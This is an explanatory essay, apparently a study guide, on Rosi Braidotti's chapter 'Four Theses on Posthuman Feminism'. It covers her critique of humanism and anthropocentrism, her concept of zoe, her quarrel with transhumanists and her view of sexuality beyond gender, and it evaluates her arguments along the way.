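# Rosi Braidotti's "Four Theses on Posthuman Feminism" (2017)

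## What is the chapter, and what background does it assume?

*Four Theses on Posthuman Feminism* is a chapter by the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, on pages 21 to 48 of Richard Grusin's essay collection *Anthropocene Feminism* (University of Minnesota Press, 2017). It is about what becomes of feminist theory without the ideas that all people share one universal human nature and that the human species stands at the centre of the world. Braidotti is a Distinguished University Professor at Utrecht University and the founding director of the Centre for the Humanities in Utrecht. She has published on feminism and the human subject since the early 1990s, and wrote an earlier book on the chapter's wider topic, *The Posthuman* (2013).

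Braidotti lists her four theses in an abstract, which stands at the head of the Polish translation, *Cztery tezy na temat feminizmu po człowieku* (2019). In plain words they are:

1. Feminism is not a humanism. Feminists should not rest their case on the Enlightenment picture of a rational "Man" who is the measure of all things.
2. Anthropos has lost its central place. Anthropos is the human being considered as a species, set above other species.
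3. Zoe is now the ruling principle. Zoe is Braidotti's word for the life of animals and other nonhuman beings, as opposed to bios, the life that philosophers have reserved for humans.
4. Sexuality is a force beyond gender. It exists before society sorts people into men and women, and the sorting never captures all of it.

Braidotti writes for readers who know several decades of feminist and French theory, and she rarely explains her terms. The theses are hard to assess without that background.

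### Humanism and antihumanism

Braidotti criticises one kind of humanism, which she ties to the European Enlightenment and which takes rational "Man" as the measure of all things. On her account, these humanists hold that only humans have self-reflective reason, and so only humans can govern themselves by rational judgement. They think this capacity entitles humans to improve themselves, individually and collectively, through science and technology, and they see history as a story of progress. Their ideal includes a standard of physical perfection as well as intellectual and moral standards, and Europeans used all of these as a test of civilisation.

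Western feminism developed within this tradition. Braidotti notes that advocates of women's emancipation, from Mary Wollstonecraft to Simone de Beauvoir, appealed to equality, which assumed a single humanity to which women belong as fully as men do. Her first thesis therefore looks odd. Critical Posthumanism's online encyclopedia entry *Feminism* begins by noting that the thesis "might seem obscure" beside feminist demands for equality.

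Readers need to understand antihumanism to follow the thesis. Antihumanism is the criticism that the universal "Man" of the humanists is a particular, historically dominant kind of person. Despite its name, it is not hostility to human beings. Braidotti takes it from the generation of French philosophers around Michel Foucault, whose *The Order of Things* appeared in English in 1970. Foucault announced the "death of Man", by which he meant the end of the habit of placing "Man" at the centre of world history. For Braidotti, the practical lesson is that once philosophers stop treating the human agent as the representative of universal reason, they can hold him to account for what he has done. She adds that even the Marxists had kept a unified subject as the engine of social change, and that this subject was male.

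In *Quattro tesi sul femminismo postumano*, an earlier Italian version of the chapter, Braidotti names Foucault and Gilles Deleuze among the philosophers she studied with, and traces her own posthumanism to their antihumanism. She also credits a different line of thought, from the anticolonial writers Aimé Césaire and Frantz Fanon, who wanted to redefine humanity after colonialism rather than abandon the idea.

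### The Anthropocene and its "human"

While philosophers were questioning the special status of "Man," scientists were arguing that human activity now shapes the earth on a geological scale. The proposed name for this period is the Anthropocene. According to *Not Just Pussy Hats on the Climate March* (Sandilands, 2017), the biologist Eugene Stoermer reputedly coined the word in the early 1980s, and the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen popularized it after 2000. Supporters say people have changed the planet so much that the Holocene, the epoch that began nearly 12,000 years ago, is over, but they disagree about when it ended. Some choose the first nuclear detonation in 1945, others the Industrial Revolution, and others the beginnings of settled farming. In 2024 the international geological authorities rejected a proposal to make the Anthropocene a formal epoch, but by then the word was established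 in the humanities.

Feminists objected to the idea of the Anthropocene almost from the start, asking who the "human" in this geological force is. Sandilands separates two complaints. The first is that blaming humanity as a whole hides the fact that some people did far more of the damage than others, and profited from it. For this reason the sociologist Jason Moore proposed "Capitalocene", which names capitalism as the cause. (Braidotti uses the same word, but takes it from a 2014 lecture by Donna Haraway, the feminist theorist of science.) The second complaint is about the image of the human. The anthropologist Anna Tsing argued that the single human actor behind the Anthropocene is again the white, male, colonising "Man" of the humanists, who stands apart from nature and treats it as raw material.

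Naming the industries and countries at fault and apportioning the blame could answer the complaint about responsibility, but it would not answer Tsing, who objects to the idea of an actor who stands outside nature and masters it. Braidotti wants to make both points. Her first two theses attack the idea of such an actor. In her conclusion she returns to responsibility, saying that "we" are in this together but warning that the phrase must not obscure differences of power.

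Giannuzzi (2017), reviewing *Anthropocene Feminism*, reads Braidotti's title as an echo of "The Climate of History: Four Theses" (2009), the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's contribution to the same debate. Chakrabarty argued that climate change breaks down the old division between natural history and human history. Braidotti quotes him on this point and asks how her colleagues in history, literary studies and philosophy are to think on a planetary scale, and over very long periods, when their disciplines have always put human beings at the centre.

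### The conference and the book

The book grew out of a conference that Grusin's institute, the Center for 21st Century Studies, held at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee from 10 to 12 April 2014. Giannuzzi dates the start of the project to autumn 2013, when Grusin was planning the event with Rebekah Sheldon, Emily Clark and Dehlia Hannah.

In the Center for 21st Century Studies' conference announcement, *Anthropocene Feminism* (2014), the organisers asked how feminists had anticipated the concept of the Anthropocene and how they might now challenge or refine it. They also asked whether a new epoch obliges feminists to rethink feminism, with more concern for the nonhuman world.

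The second question is more serious than it may seem. Feminists had long accused people of dominating and destroying the earth. The organisers saw that the new concept confirms the accusation but also "deprives feminism of some of the normative ground" for making it. One way to read this worry is that it makes sense to accuse someone only if they could have acted otherwise. If humans now act on the planet as glaciers or volcanoes do, regardless of what anyone intends, it becomes less clear whom to accuse. And if no untouched nature remains, nobody can appeal to it as the thing wronged.

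Braidotti's chapter was probably added to the collection after the conference, presumably at Grusin's invitation. She does not appear in the Center for 21st Century Studies' *Schedule* for the three days, but each of the book's eight other main contributions has at least one author or interviewee who does. Claire Colebrook, Elizabeth Povinelli, Stacy Alaimo, Myra Hird, Juliana Spahr and Natalie Jeremijenko gave plenary talks, and Lynne Huffer and Jill Schneiderman spoke in smaller sessions.

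The other chapters in the volume are fairly varied. Hird and Alexander Zahara write about waste in the Canadian Arctic, and Schneiderman, a geologist, writes about the politics of naming epochs. The contributors also disagree with one another. By Giannuzzi's account, Huffer questions the use of "life itself" as a foundation for ethics, whereas Braidotti comes close to proposing that foundation in her third thesis.

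### Social construction and active matter

Much of the chapter concerns a dispute among feminists about nature. Social constructionism is the view that social norms and language produce identities such as gender. It appeals to feminists because people can change norms, whereas they could do little about women's subordination if biology caused it. Braidotti associates the view above all with Judith Butler's *Gender Trouble*.

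According to Braidotti, constructionism led its proponents to habitually treat nature only as a source of inequality, something to escape or expose. This did limited harm when the topic was wages or the family, but it is a serious handicap when the topic is climate or bacteria, since carbon dioxide warms the air regardless of social norms.

Feminist new materialism is a response to this. It is a group of theories that treat matter and bodies as active, and not only as objects of social meaning. Sandilands writes that its proponents dispute the assumption that human agency differs in kind and degree from the activity of all other matter, and that they have opened conversations with the natural sciences. Braidotti points to Karen Barad, who coined the terms "posthumanist performativity" and "agential realism", and to Alaimo, who describes human bodies as porous to their surroundings. Alaimo's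 talk in Milwaukee illustrates this with seawater, whose chemistry affects sea creatures and, through them, people. Acidifying oceans dissolve the creatures' shells, and she asked people in industrial societies to imagine "our own shells on acid".

Braidotti's version is vital materialism, the view that there is one kind of matter and that it organises itself. She draws it from Spinoza and Deleuze. In a passage that Giannuzzi quotes, she urges feminists to "emphasize process ontologies that reconceptualize the connection to the nonhuman, vital forces". A process ontology treats the world as consisting of processes and relations more than of fixed things. In the same passage she asks feminists not to work with constructionist methods *alone*, so she still allows those methods. Her tone is much harsher when she discusses Butler and sexuality.

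### Two ways of being posthuman

Braidotti calls her position critical posthumanism. It combines criticism of humanism with criticism of anthropocentrism, the treatment of the human species as central or superior. She refers to "the convergence of posthumanist and postanthropocentric discourses" in the abstract of another 2017 article, "Posthuman Critical Theory". The two criticisms are separate, since a feminist may reject the "Man" of the Enlightenment and still assume that people matter more than animals. Braidotti thinks much feminist and postcolonial scholarship stopped at the first criticism. She had given each criticism its own chapter in *The Posthuman*.

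Braidotti is keen to distinguish "posthuman" in this sense from transhumanism, the programme of enhancing human beings by technology. She does not mean an improved creature of the future, which is closer to what transhumanists hope for. In the main text of the Italian version, she names the "transhumanists of Oxford", cites Nick Bostrom, and mentions their plans for brain-computer interfaces and "super intelligence". The published chapter reduces the contrast to a footnote that doesn't mention Oxford.

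The footnote describes transhumanism as analytic posthumanism combined with normative neohumanism. Transhumanists accept Braidotti's descriptive claim that technology is changing what a human being is, but they keep the Enlightenment values of reason, progress and universal moral principles. Critical posthumanists doubt those values, or at least doubt that they were ever as universal as their defenders supposed. Braidotti states her position in the footnote but does not examine any transhumanist argument, so she gives readers no reason to share it.

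### The versions of the text, and what kind of text it is

The Italian version came first. It dates from between 2014 and 2016, since Braidotti cites her 2014 publications in it and its opening note lists the English book as due in 2016. It is fuller in places. Braidotti spends longer on the ecofeminists Maria Mies and Vandana Shiva, and she explains her antihumanism through her situation as an antifascist and antiracist European. The heading of the first thesis is also milder: feminism is not *(only)* a humanism. With the "only", feminists can keep their humanist inheritance and add to it. The English heading omits the word and sounds like a complete break with humanism, though Braidotti's discussion beneath it is more accommodating.

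The English chapter followed in 2017, and Utrecht University's repository lists an open access copy. Aleksandra Derra's Polish translation went online in the journal *Avant* on 31 December 2019, eight days after the journal received it. The translation is in volume X according to *Avant*'s web page, but volume XI according to the file. Derra's Polish term for "posthuman feminism" literally means "feminism after the human". Braidotti later reused parts of the chapter in her book *Posthuman Feminism* (2022).

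In the abstract, Braidotti calls the chapter a "cartography" of the points where feminism meets the posthuman predicament. This method, which she also uses elsewhere, maps theoretical positions together with the power relations that produce and sustain them. In the Italian version, she says that drawing such maps is the main challenge for feminist theory, because the forms of power that feminists face are diverse and often contradict each other. She likewise treats the idea of the posthuman as a tool for finding one's way, not as a new general concept of humanity.

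Because of this method, Braidotti's 28-page chapter has a bibliography of more than 140 works. In a typical paragraph, she names a field, such as feminist science studies or animal studies, reports that its scholars have moved away from the human as their centre, and cites several of them. She then makes a proposal, often in the form "I would argue" or "we need". Giannuzzi describes the result as an essay "in the shape of statements".

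Readers who expect premises and a conclusion will be frustrated, with some reason. That many feminists have turned to nonhuman life is evidence of a trend among scholars, but no number of names can establish that they were right to do so. The survey should be judged as a map, by whether it puts the positions in the right places and leaves out nothing important. The proposals need reasons of their own, and Braidotti says a good deal about what is wrong with "Man" but rather little about why anyone should believe that there is only one kind of matter. In a separate essay, *Anthropos Redux*, she again offers a cartography of the Anthropocene but also sets out to defend Spinoza's monism, the doctrine that everything is part of a single substance.

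## Why does Braidotti reject humanism and the central place of the human species?

### How "Man" became the standard

When feminists from Wollstonecraft to Beauvoir appealed to equality, they assumed what Braidotti calls "an unproblematic belonging to the same category of humanity" (quoted in English by Critical Posthumanism). She adds that they tended to picture the natural order as "servitude, violence, and brutality", something women had to leave behind. Their case for equality therefore placed women beside men and both above nature. Braidotti's first thesis is that feminists should not simply seek admission to this humanity, and her second is that humanity does not stand above nature.

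Braidotti acknowledges what the older feminists achieved. In *The Posthuman*, she credits Beauvoir with the principle that a feminist philosopher can only account for herself by considering the situation of all women, and says that feminists of the 1960s turned this principle into political sisterhood. But she objects to the standard human whom women were supposed to resemble.

The "Man" of humanism is an ideal, not an average of actual people. The philosopher Luce Irigaray pointed out that this supposedly abstract human being was male. Theorists of race, among them Kimberlé Crenshaw, added that he was white, European and able-bodied, and headed a heterosexual family. On Braidotti's own list he also lives in a city, speaks the standard language and is a full citizen of a recognised state. Most people lack several of these traits. In *The Posthuman* she calls the human "a normative convention",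 meaning that a rule for judging people has been treated as a description of them. She doesn't think this makes the idea bad in itself, but it does make the idea useful for excluding people.

Humanists equated being a subject with rational consciousness and moral self-control, and described everyone and everything else by what they lacked. As a result, Braidotti writes, "to be 'different from' came to mean to be 'less than'". She includes women, colonised and indigenous peoples, animals and the earth among these others. Those at the top could then treat the lives of the others as disposable. Following the race theorist Paul Gilroy, Braidotti adds that they also became ignorant, because someone who is convinced that another culture is inferior has little reason to study it.

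This is also how she explains Eurocentrism. Europeans who held the ideal saw Europe as the home of reason, not only a place. They believed others could acquire this reason by accepting the right discipline, so colonial rulers could present conquest as education. One of her examples in *The Posthuman* is the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who defended reason against fascism in the 1930s but still treated critical reason as European in origin. Cases like this lead Braidotti to call Eurocentrism "a structural element of our cultural practice". On this view, well-meaning people cannot drop it as they might an attitude and keep the rest of humanism unchanged.

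If men modelled "humanity" on themselves, they may simply have applied a good idea badly, and anyone who complains that they left women out seems to assume that women should have been included. But Irigaray, whom Braidotti cites here, asks whom women are supposed to equal. If an employer gives men and women the same sick leave and makes no provision for pregnancy, the rule is the same for everybody, but whoever wrote it had a male body in mind, and applying it more consistently will not help. A humanist can reply that a better idea of equality would take pregnancy into account. That seems right to me, but it means changing the idea of the standard human, which is much of what Braidotti wants.

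### The humanists she admires

Braidotti also discusses at length writers who did not want to abandon humanism. On her account, Césaire and Fanon saw it as an unfinished project that Europeans had betrayed through colonial violence. She quotes the literary critic Edward Said's view that one can be "critical of Humanism in the name of Humanism". Said also thought it understandable that colonised people should revive suppressed languages and celebrate glorious ancestors, though he was wary of the nationalism that could result. Gilroy regards colonialism and fascism as betrayals of Enlightenment ideals that he intends to keep. He and other theorists of race are also cautious because people who were never allowed to be full subjects have little reason to celebrate when philosophers announce the end of the subject.

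Others begin outside Europe. Shiva and Mies propose new universal values based on needs such as food, shelter, safety, education, dignity and affection. They reject equality if it means copying men, and they also reject economic development based on copying the West. Braidotti also mentions Ubuntu, the African humanism often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people.

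These writers help Braidotti to argue that criticism of European "Man" need not end in relativism or nihilism, but they also pose a problem for her thesis. If Gilroy is right, the colonisers violated humanist ideals, whereas Braidotti often writes as if they were putting those ideals into practice. The history supports a more modest claim, which she also makes, that Europeans combined reason, tolerance and equality before the law with conquest and terror. This shows that humanist ideals do not prevent atrocities, but not that they cause them. Fanon or Said could accept the more modest claim without changing their views.

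### "Not a humanism" or "not only a humanism"?

Braidotti's conclusion in the 2017 chapter is narrower than its heading, which says that feminism is not a humanism. She writes that feminism is firmly antihumanist to the extent that it rejects Eurocentric humanism. But a feminist who draws on Fanon or Ubuntu also rejects Eurocentric humanism and is still a humanist. Braidotti herself says that social movements since the 1970s have developed either an activist antihumanism or a radical neohumanism. Her argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that "feminism is not only a humanism", or perhaps that "feminism is not *that* humanism".

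The history of the heading also suggests that Braidotti rejects humanism only in part. The Italian version included "(solo)", meaning "only". The 2017 version dropped the word, but Braidotti called the first chapter of her 2022 book "Feminism Is Not (Only) a Humanism". She had already made this concession in 2013, when she wrote in *The Posthuman* that antihumanists' criticism of the humanist image of Man "does not amount to a complete rejection". She values the humanists' solidarity, their commitment to social justice and their respect for science against religious dogma. She also admits that antihumanists often end up defending humanist ideals, "freedom being my favourite one".

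In the same book, Braidotti does argue for rejecting humanism as a whole. She says that she cannot separate its good elements from the bad, because individualism breeds selfishness and self-determination can turn into domination. But she also tries to keep humanism's freedom and discard its arrogance, which would be impossible if the good and bad really were inseparable. And the risk of domination is a reason to be careful with self-determination, but it doesn't justify giving it up.

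Braidotti presents the philosopher Martha Nussbaum as holding that only universal values can give compassion and respect for others a solid foundation. Braidotti replies that this universalism is parochial, because it belongs to American liberal individualism and ignores what feminists and postcolonial writers have said about the place from which a person speaks. A committed humanist would answer that this may be a fair account of where Nussbaum's values come from, but it leaves open whether they hold for everyone. Braidotti needs some values that do, since she condemns the way Europe treats migrants and refugees and presumably thinks it is wrong by more than local standards.

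The thesis is more convincing as advice to Europeans. In the Italian version, Braidotti ties her antihumanism to her own position and argues that newcomers cannot be the only ones to change in a multiethnic Europe. People who used to occupy the centre must also change, and give up the idea that it belongs to them. Because the humanist tradition flatters them, they have reasons to distrust it that Fanon did not have.

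### The quarrel with the transhumanists

Braidotti discusses transhumanists much more briefly. In the Italian text, she presents those at Oxford as today's most fervent believers in human perfectibility. The "super intelligence" programme she ascribes to them may allude to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though she doesn't cite it. Both the Italian text and the 2017 footnote refer to an article by Bostrom (2005), *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, for their plans to enhance the brain.

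Braidotti thinks, plausibly, that transhumanists extend Enlightenment humanism. A person with an enhanced brain would have more of the reason that the humanists prized. Transhumanists would therefore keep nearly the same ideal of the human, even while greatly changing the human body.

Transhumanists acknowledge their humanist ancestry but do not consider it a fault. "Transhumanism has roots in rational humanism," writes Bostrom, who traces those roots from the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who in 1486 described man as the free shaper of himself, to Bacon and Condorcet. Another transhumanist, Max More, suggested a calendar that begins with the publication of Bacon's *Novum Organum*, according to Critical Posthumanism. Zoltán Boldizsár Simon observes that transhumanists can have Enlightenment roots without accepting the whole Enlightenment, and that they offer what they consider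 an improved version. Said and Gilroy say something quite similar about humanism, and Braidotti welcomes it from them. Her best explanation for the difference would probably be that Said and Gilroy want to change who counts as human, whereas transhumanists want to enhance human abilities.

Some of what Bostrom writes fits her description poorly. He says transhumanists care about "the welfare of all humans (and other sentient beings)", so their concern extends beyond people. He reports that they disagree about whether machine intelligence will bring sudden, radical change. In his abstract, he adds that transhumanism "does not depend on the feasibility of such radical technologies" as superintelligence.

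Bostrom also acknowledges the violence done in the name of human improvement. He recounts that American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963, and that the Nazis murdered millions whom they considered inferior. He warns against imposing a vision of a better world from the centre, and says that transhumanists emphasise individual liberty. Someone who shares Braidotti's view of "Man" could draw a different lesson from this history. The American victims included deaf, blind and disabled people, who fell short of somebody's standard of a good human specimen. Parents and employers who freely chose enhancements could spread such a standard without coercion. Braidotti does not develop this objection in her footnote, but it is stronger than pointing to the transhumanists' intellectual ancestors.

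### Why the species is harder to give up

Braidotti thinks feminists and antiracists had the easier task when they challenged "Man", because they did so on behalf of other people. Challenging Anthropos, the idea of the human species as central, means bringing animals, insects, plants and bacteria into politics, and eventually the planet.

In Braidotti's view, the human species has lost its central place in the sense that it no longer has the right to treat its own interests as the measure of everything, even though it affects the earth more than ever. In the Italian version, she says that the word "Anthropocene" refers both to the power humans have acquired and to its possibly lethal consequences for everything else, and that this gives humans a different burden of responsibility.

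This is harder to accept partly for academic reasons. In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti recalls a meeting of the Dutch Royal Academy of Sciences at which a professor of cognitive science called the humanities unfit for contemporary science, and therefore for government funding. He accused them of anthropocentrism and of "methodological nationalism", the habit of treating one's own nation as the natural frame for research. The attack alarmed her, but she makes both accusations herself in the 2017 chapter. She wants the humanities to reform rather than close.

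Braidotti finds even newer fields, such as gender studies, postcolonial studies and media studies, badly prepared for the Anthropocene. Their scholars are good at showing that "Man" has a history, but they now need to talk to biologists and computer scientists as well.

Braidotti also takes up Chakrabarty's problem of scale. Historians usually explain events by what people wanted, believed or feared, but nobody set out to warm the planet. The warming results from billions of acts over some two centuries, and its effects may outlast every present-day state. Historians can still describe the coal owners and the ministers, but their intentions explain only a small part of the result.

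Braidotti also asks whether scholars can discuss human extinction in a secular and rigorous way without losing their academic credibility. Bostrom, the transhumanist in her footnote, had already set himself a similar task in the article she cites. He says that questions about the long-term fate of intelligent life call for critical reason and the best available evidence, without wishful thinking or mysticism.

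By contrast, Braidotti says, natural scientists move away from anthropocentrism fairly easily. This is true only in one sense. A biologist will readily describe humans as one species among others, but may still kill mice to develop drugs for people. Susen (2022), in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, summarises Braidotti as rejecting both "human exceptionalism" and "species supremacism". The biologist has given up exceptionalism but still puts humans above other species. Chakrabarty's collapse of natural history into human history is likewise an argument against exceptionalism, but it does not show that other species have equal claims. To show that, Braidotti needs the account of nonhuman life in her third thesis.

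### Disloyalty to one's own kind

The move away from anthropocentrism is also emotionally difficult. Braidotti describes it as disloyalty to one's own species and expects it to bring a sense of loss and even pain. How badly people take it depends on how strongly they identify with the species and how they feel about technology.

Braidotti recommends defamiliarisation, a method by which people detach themselves from a familiar picture of who they are and learn to see themselves through a wider set of relations. Feminists have already done this by learning to treat conventional femininity and masculinity as institutions rather than as facts about themselves. Antiracist writers did the same with the privileges of whiteness. Braidotti wants people to go further and question the habits that come with being human.

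The comparison is helpful up to a point. Women who unlearned femininity had other women to do it with, and when philosophers praised "Man", the people this ideal excluded could object. Bacteria can't object, so people will still decide what bacteria need, however far they detach themselves from their own species.

Braidotti partly concedes this. In the Italian version, she says that anthropomorphism is the specific place from which humans live and think, and that recognising this is the first step against anthropocentrism. In other words, people cannot stop having a human body and point of view, but they can stop mistaking that point of view for the only one that matters. (The Polish translation uses "anthropocentrism" in both halves of the sentence, which makes it nearly a contradiction, so the Italian wording is probably closer to what she means.) On this reading, she asks for something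 feasible, though less dramatic than "disloyalty" suggests.

### Firestone, Haraway and the machines

Feminists are divided about technology, and Braidotti has long been among the enthusiasts. She says that suspicion of science and technology belongs to the classical feminist tradition and its Marxist roots. Her exception is Shulamith Firestone, who hoped in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970) that artificial reproduction would free women from childbearing.

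Braidotti gives Haraway far more credit. In the "Cyborg Manifesto" of the mid-1980s, Haraway used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to attack the sharp divisions between human and animal, nature and culture, and male and female. She objected to the old association of women and non-Europeans with nature, and answered it by denying that nature and culture were two separate sides, rather than by moving these groups to the side of culture. Braidotti dates the collective feminist departure from Anthropos to this work. According to Critical Posthumanism, Haraway has "no patience" with the word "posthuman" and prefers to talk about compost.

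Braidotti should distinguish the two writers more sharply. Firestone loved technology because she saw it as a way for women to escape nature, so she still accepted the old view of nature as servitude. Many ecofeminists distrust technology but stopped placing humans at the center long ago. A feminist's view of technology is therefore a poor guide to whether she places humans at the center, and Braidotti's enthusiasm for technology does little to support her second thesis.

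She does try to temper the enthusiasm. She writes that a posthuman feminist remains committed to social justice and does not forget that a third of the world's population has no access to electricity. That figure is too high. Official estimates for the mid-2010s put the share at roughly one person in seven, or about a billion people, which is still a lot of people to leave out of a theory about technologically mediated life.

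### Who "we" are

The same inequality troubles Braidotti when she says "we" at the end of the chapter. She is suspicious of a popular call for humanity to unite because everyone is vulnerable and fears extinction, which she considers hasty and self-interested. She says feminist, postcolonial and race theorists were quick to call it hypocritical and brought questions of power back into the debate on climate change. She names Chakrabarty among them, which is a little strange, since his essay is best known for asking people to think of themselves as a species. In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti adds that closer global connections have not reliably made people more tolerant, and that xenophobia and armed violence have grown alongside them.

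Braidotti would rather base the "we" on a compassionate recognition that people depend on many others, most of whom are not human in form. She rejects guilt over ancestral violence as a basis for it.

I doubt that dependence and vulnerability can be separated so neatly. A farmer who recognises that she depends on pollinating insects has good reason to fear their disappearance. Braidotti could reply that it matters whether people dwell on their dependence or their vulnerability. Frightened people may look after themselves first and close the border, as in the "Fortress Europe" that she deplores, while people who think about what they receive from others may be more willing to share. This is plausible, but she offers no evidence for it.

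Braidotti accepts that "we" are in this together because the problems are global, but people do not face them on equal terms. She writes that class, race, gender, age and physical ability continue to determine who has access to "humanity". She thinks people have yet to form this "we", and she allows that different groups may already be working on versions of it that contradict one another.

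## What does the chapter say about nonhuman life, technology and sexuality?

### Zoe and "bare life"

Braidotti's third thesis rests on the contrast between two Greek words for life, bios for human life and zoe for nonhuman life. But zoe also goes on inside people, as when a wound closes or gut bacteria multiply without anyone deciding that they should. Davis and Braidotti (2016), in *The Amoderns*, repeat Braidotti's earlier definition of zoe as "the mindless vitality of Life carrying on independently and regardless of rational control". Calling zoe the ruling principle means, roughly, that thinkers should start from this shared life and treat human life as one part of it.

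Many readers will know the two words from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, whose *Homo Sacer* (1995) made "bare life" a common term in political theory. Bare life is the life of a person whom a ruler has stripped of legal protection, so that anyone may kill him without committing murder. Agamben took his model from an obscure figure in Roman law, and his main modern example is the concentration camp. He argues that rulers exert power over zoe chiefly by exposing people to death. Braidotti doesn't cite him in the 2017 chapter and, in contrast to him, she emphasizes how zoe grows, reproduces and forms new combinations.

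Agamben's and Braidotti's accounts of life are compatible as descriptions. A refugee whom no state protects has bare life in Agamben's sense, and the continued healing of her body is an example of life in Braidotti's sense. But a reader of Agamben will look for the ruler who withdrew the protection, while a reader of Braidotti will look first for the ties that keep the refugee alive.

### Life as capital

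Braidotti thinks investors stopped treating humans as special before most philosophers did. Nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science increasingly overlap, and researchers in these fields can treat a stem cell, a seed and a human nerve alike as carriers of information, which firms then buy and sell. Braidotti calls this an opportunistic form of postanthropocentrism and a cynical democratisation that makes all organisms equal by putting them up for sale.

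Braidotti relies here on Patricia Clough and Melinda Cooper. Clough argues that firms reduce bodies to data about their energy and capacities, which makes the bodies comparable. Firms can then "value one form of life against another, one vital capacity against another", as Clough writes in a passage that Braidotti quotes in *The Posthuman*. Cooper calls the new economy "life as surplus", meaning that the growth of cells and organisms has itself become a source of profit. She points out that property law now extends from patents on molecules to catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens.

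Police forces and armies use the same kind of data. Braidotti takes a list of techniques from Clough: DNA tests, brain imaging, "brain fingerprinting", body heat detection, and iris and hand recognition. She thinks these go beyond the biopolitics Foucault described, the government of populations through matters such as birth and health. Officials now also calculate the risk that whole sections of the world's population pose. Braidotti connects this with what the political theorist Achille Mbembe calls necropolitics, rule by deciding who may live and who must die.

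It is generous to call such an economy "postanthropocentric", since people own the firms and buy the drugs and seeds, and hens sit in battery cages because humans want eggs. Investors have given up the idea that human bodies are off limits as raw material, though the law still partly restrains them. The United States, for example, has barred patents on human organisms since 2011. Braidotti allows for part of this when she writes in *The Posthuman* that the market economy is not automatically posthumanist. It has kept the humanist individual, as a consumer who owns himself and chooses what to buy.

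Braidotti responds to the trade in life by proposing equality among species, grounded in vital materialism. She calls this a "materialist, secular, grounded and unsentimental response", a phrase that Davis and Braidotti also quote. The market makes animals equal in one sense, since it treats them all as "equally disposable". Braidotti instead wants an equality in which no species may treat the others as disposable, and she looks for alliances between species.

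### An illustration: the patented soybean

An American lawsuit, which Braidotti does not discuss, can illustrate the difference. Monsanto had patented a soybean that survives the weedkiller glyphosate, and farmers who bought the seed agreed not to save any of the harvest for planting. Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, bought cheap mixed soybeans from a grain elevator instead. He planted them, sprayed the field with glyphosate, and kept seed from the plants that survived. When Monsanto sued, he argued among other things that soybeans copy themselves naturally. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him in 2013, finding that Bowman, not the bean, had controlled the copying.

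Monsanto valued the soybean for its patented trait and saw the plant's ability to reproduce as a threat to next year's sales. Braidotti would draw the opposite conclusion from that ability. Monsanto's engineers added one trait to a plant that grows by itself, with nitrogen from soil bacteria, and that farmers had been breeding for thousands of years. She borrows Shiva's word "biopiracy" for this sort of ownership. She would also ask how the weedkiller affects the insects and the neighbours.

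Bowman is an imperfect example for Braidotti, though, because he also wanted to spray weeds, which organise themselves at least as well as soybeans do. If all species are equal, the farmer needs a reason to spare the soybeans and kill the weeds, and it is hard to see how Braidotti could get one from self-organisation.

### From self-organising matter to an ethics

Braidotti's argument is roughly that human bodies and brains consist of the same self-organising matter as everything else, so humans are continuous with other beings and depend on them. She concludes that humans should treat other species as equals.

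The last step is the doubtful one, because someone can accept that humans are continuous with other species and still put humans first, like the biologist who rejects human exceptionalism but still kills mice. Spinoza, from whom Braidotti takes the doctrine of a single substance, saw no conflict between that doctrine and his claim in the *Ethics* that people may use animals as they please because animals have a different nature.

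Braidotti could reply that she judges relations as Spinoza does, by whether they increase or reduce what each being involved can do, and does not deduce duties from facts. Elsewhere, she credits him with classifying all entities by their forces and their "affective impact upon other entities". In the 2016 interview, she calls this way of judging an ethology, after the study of animal behaviour, and denies that it means "anything goes". It gives her a reason to object to a monopoly on seed, which leaves many farmers able to do less. It is less helpful with malaria, where the parasite benefits by harming the child. Someone has to decide that the child matters more, and the principle that species are equal makes this harder to justify.

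Braidotti also defends vital materialism on political grounds. She thinks it gives a better understanding of how power works in advanced capitalism, and so leads to better forms of resistance. Perhaps it does, but a good analysis of capitalism can serve executives equally well, so it can't be the reason for choosing resistance. Braidotti herself remarks in the interview that business schools teach *A Thousand Plateaus*, by Deleuze and Félix Guattari, because "people want to understand how the world works".

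Braidotti concedes much of this. In the chapter, she calls it a paradox for feminists that matter is intelligent and organises itself, yet this does not in itself abolish or improve differences of power. In *The Posthuman*, she adds that the blurring of old categories "in many ways increases" these differences. Her objection to the trade in life must therefore come largely from her commitment to social justice, which she does not derive from her theory of matter. Vital materialism can still help her identify which beings to consider when she asks what is just, and it is better suited to this smaller task than to grounding an ethics.

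### Why humans keep their human form

In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti criticises theorists who dispense with the human subject altogether. She insists that "one needs at least some subject position", because an ethics also needs people who can answer for what they do. She wants this subject to be bodily and dependent on others. She says people think with the whole body, and recommends an alliance with philosophers of the "extended mind" such as Andy Clark, who argue that thinking happens partly in tools and surroundings.

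Braidotti holds that humans remain anthropomorphic because they can only live and judge from a human body. A zoologist, for example, can learn what a bat does with echoes without hearing them as the bat does. Braidotti thinks that people can become "zoe-centred" only by accepting this human frame and its limits. She still hopes for change within it, where people might become anthropomorphic "bodies without organs", Deleuze and Guattari's phrase for a body considered apart from the fixed functions that its present organisation gives it.

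Braidotti says that technology has always belonged to the human form. She reports a consensus that there was never an original humanity without tools, only an "originary technicity". Following Guattari, she also joins the self-organisation of living things to that of machines. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had coined "autopoiesis" for the way a living system, such as a cell, continually produces its own parts. They contrasted this with machines that produce something else, such as a car factory. Guattari deliberately stretched the term to include machines. As a result, "self-organising" no longer distinguishes living things from machines, and Braidotti needs it to do so if zoe is to mean life.

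### Sexuality beyond gender

Braidotti's fourth thesis also begins with technology. Anatomists used to sort people into sexes and races by visible features. Biologists now look for differences in cells and genetic codes, and sellers have less use for visible markers. Braidotti describes advanced capitalism as "post-gender" because it readily accommodates androgyny, though a clothing company can sell the same jacket to men and women and still pay its seamstresses badly. She also considers advanced capitalism post-racial, in that it no longer classifies people by skin colour, but still "profoundly racist".

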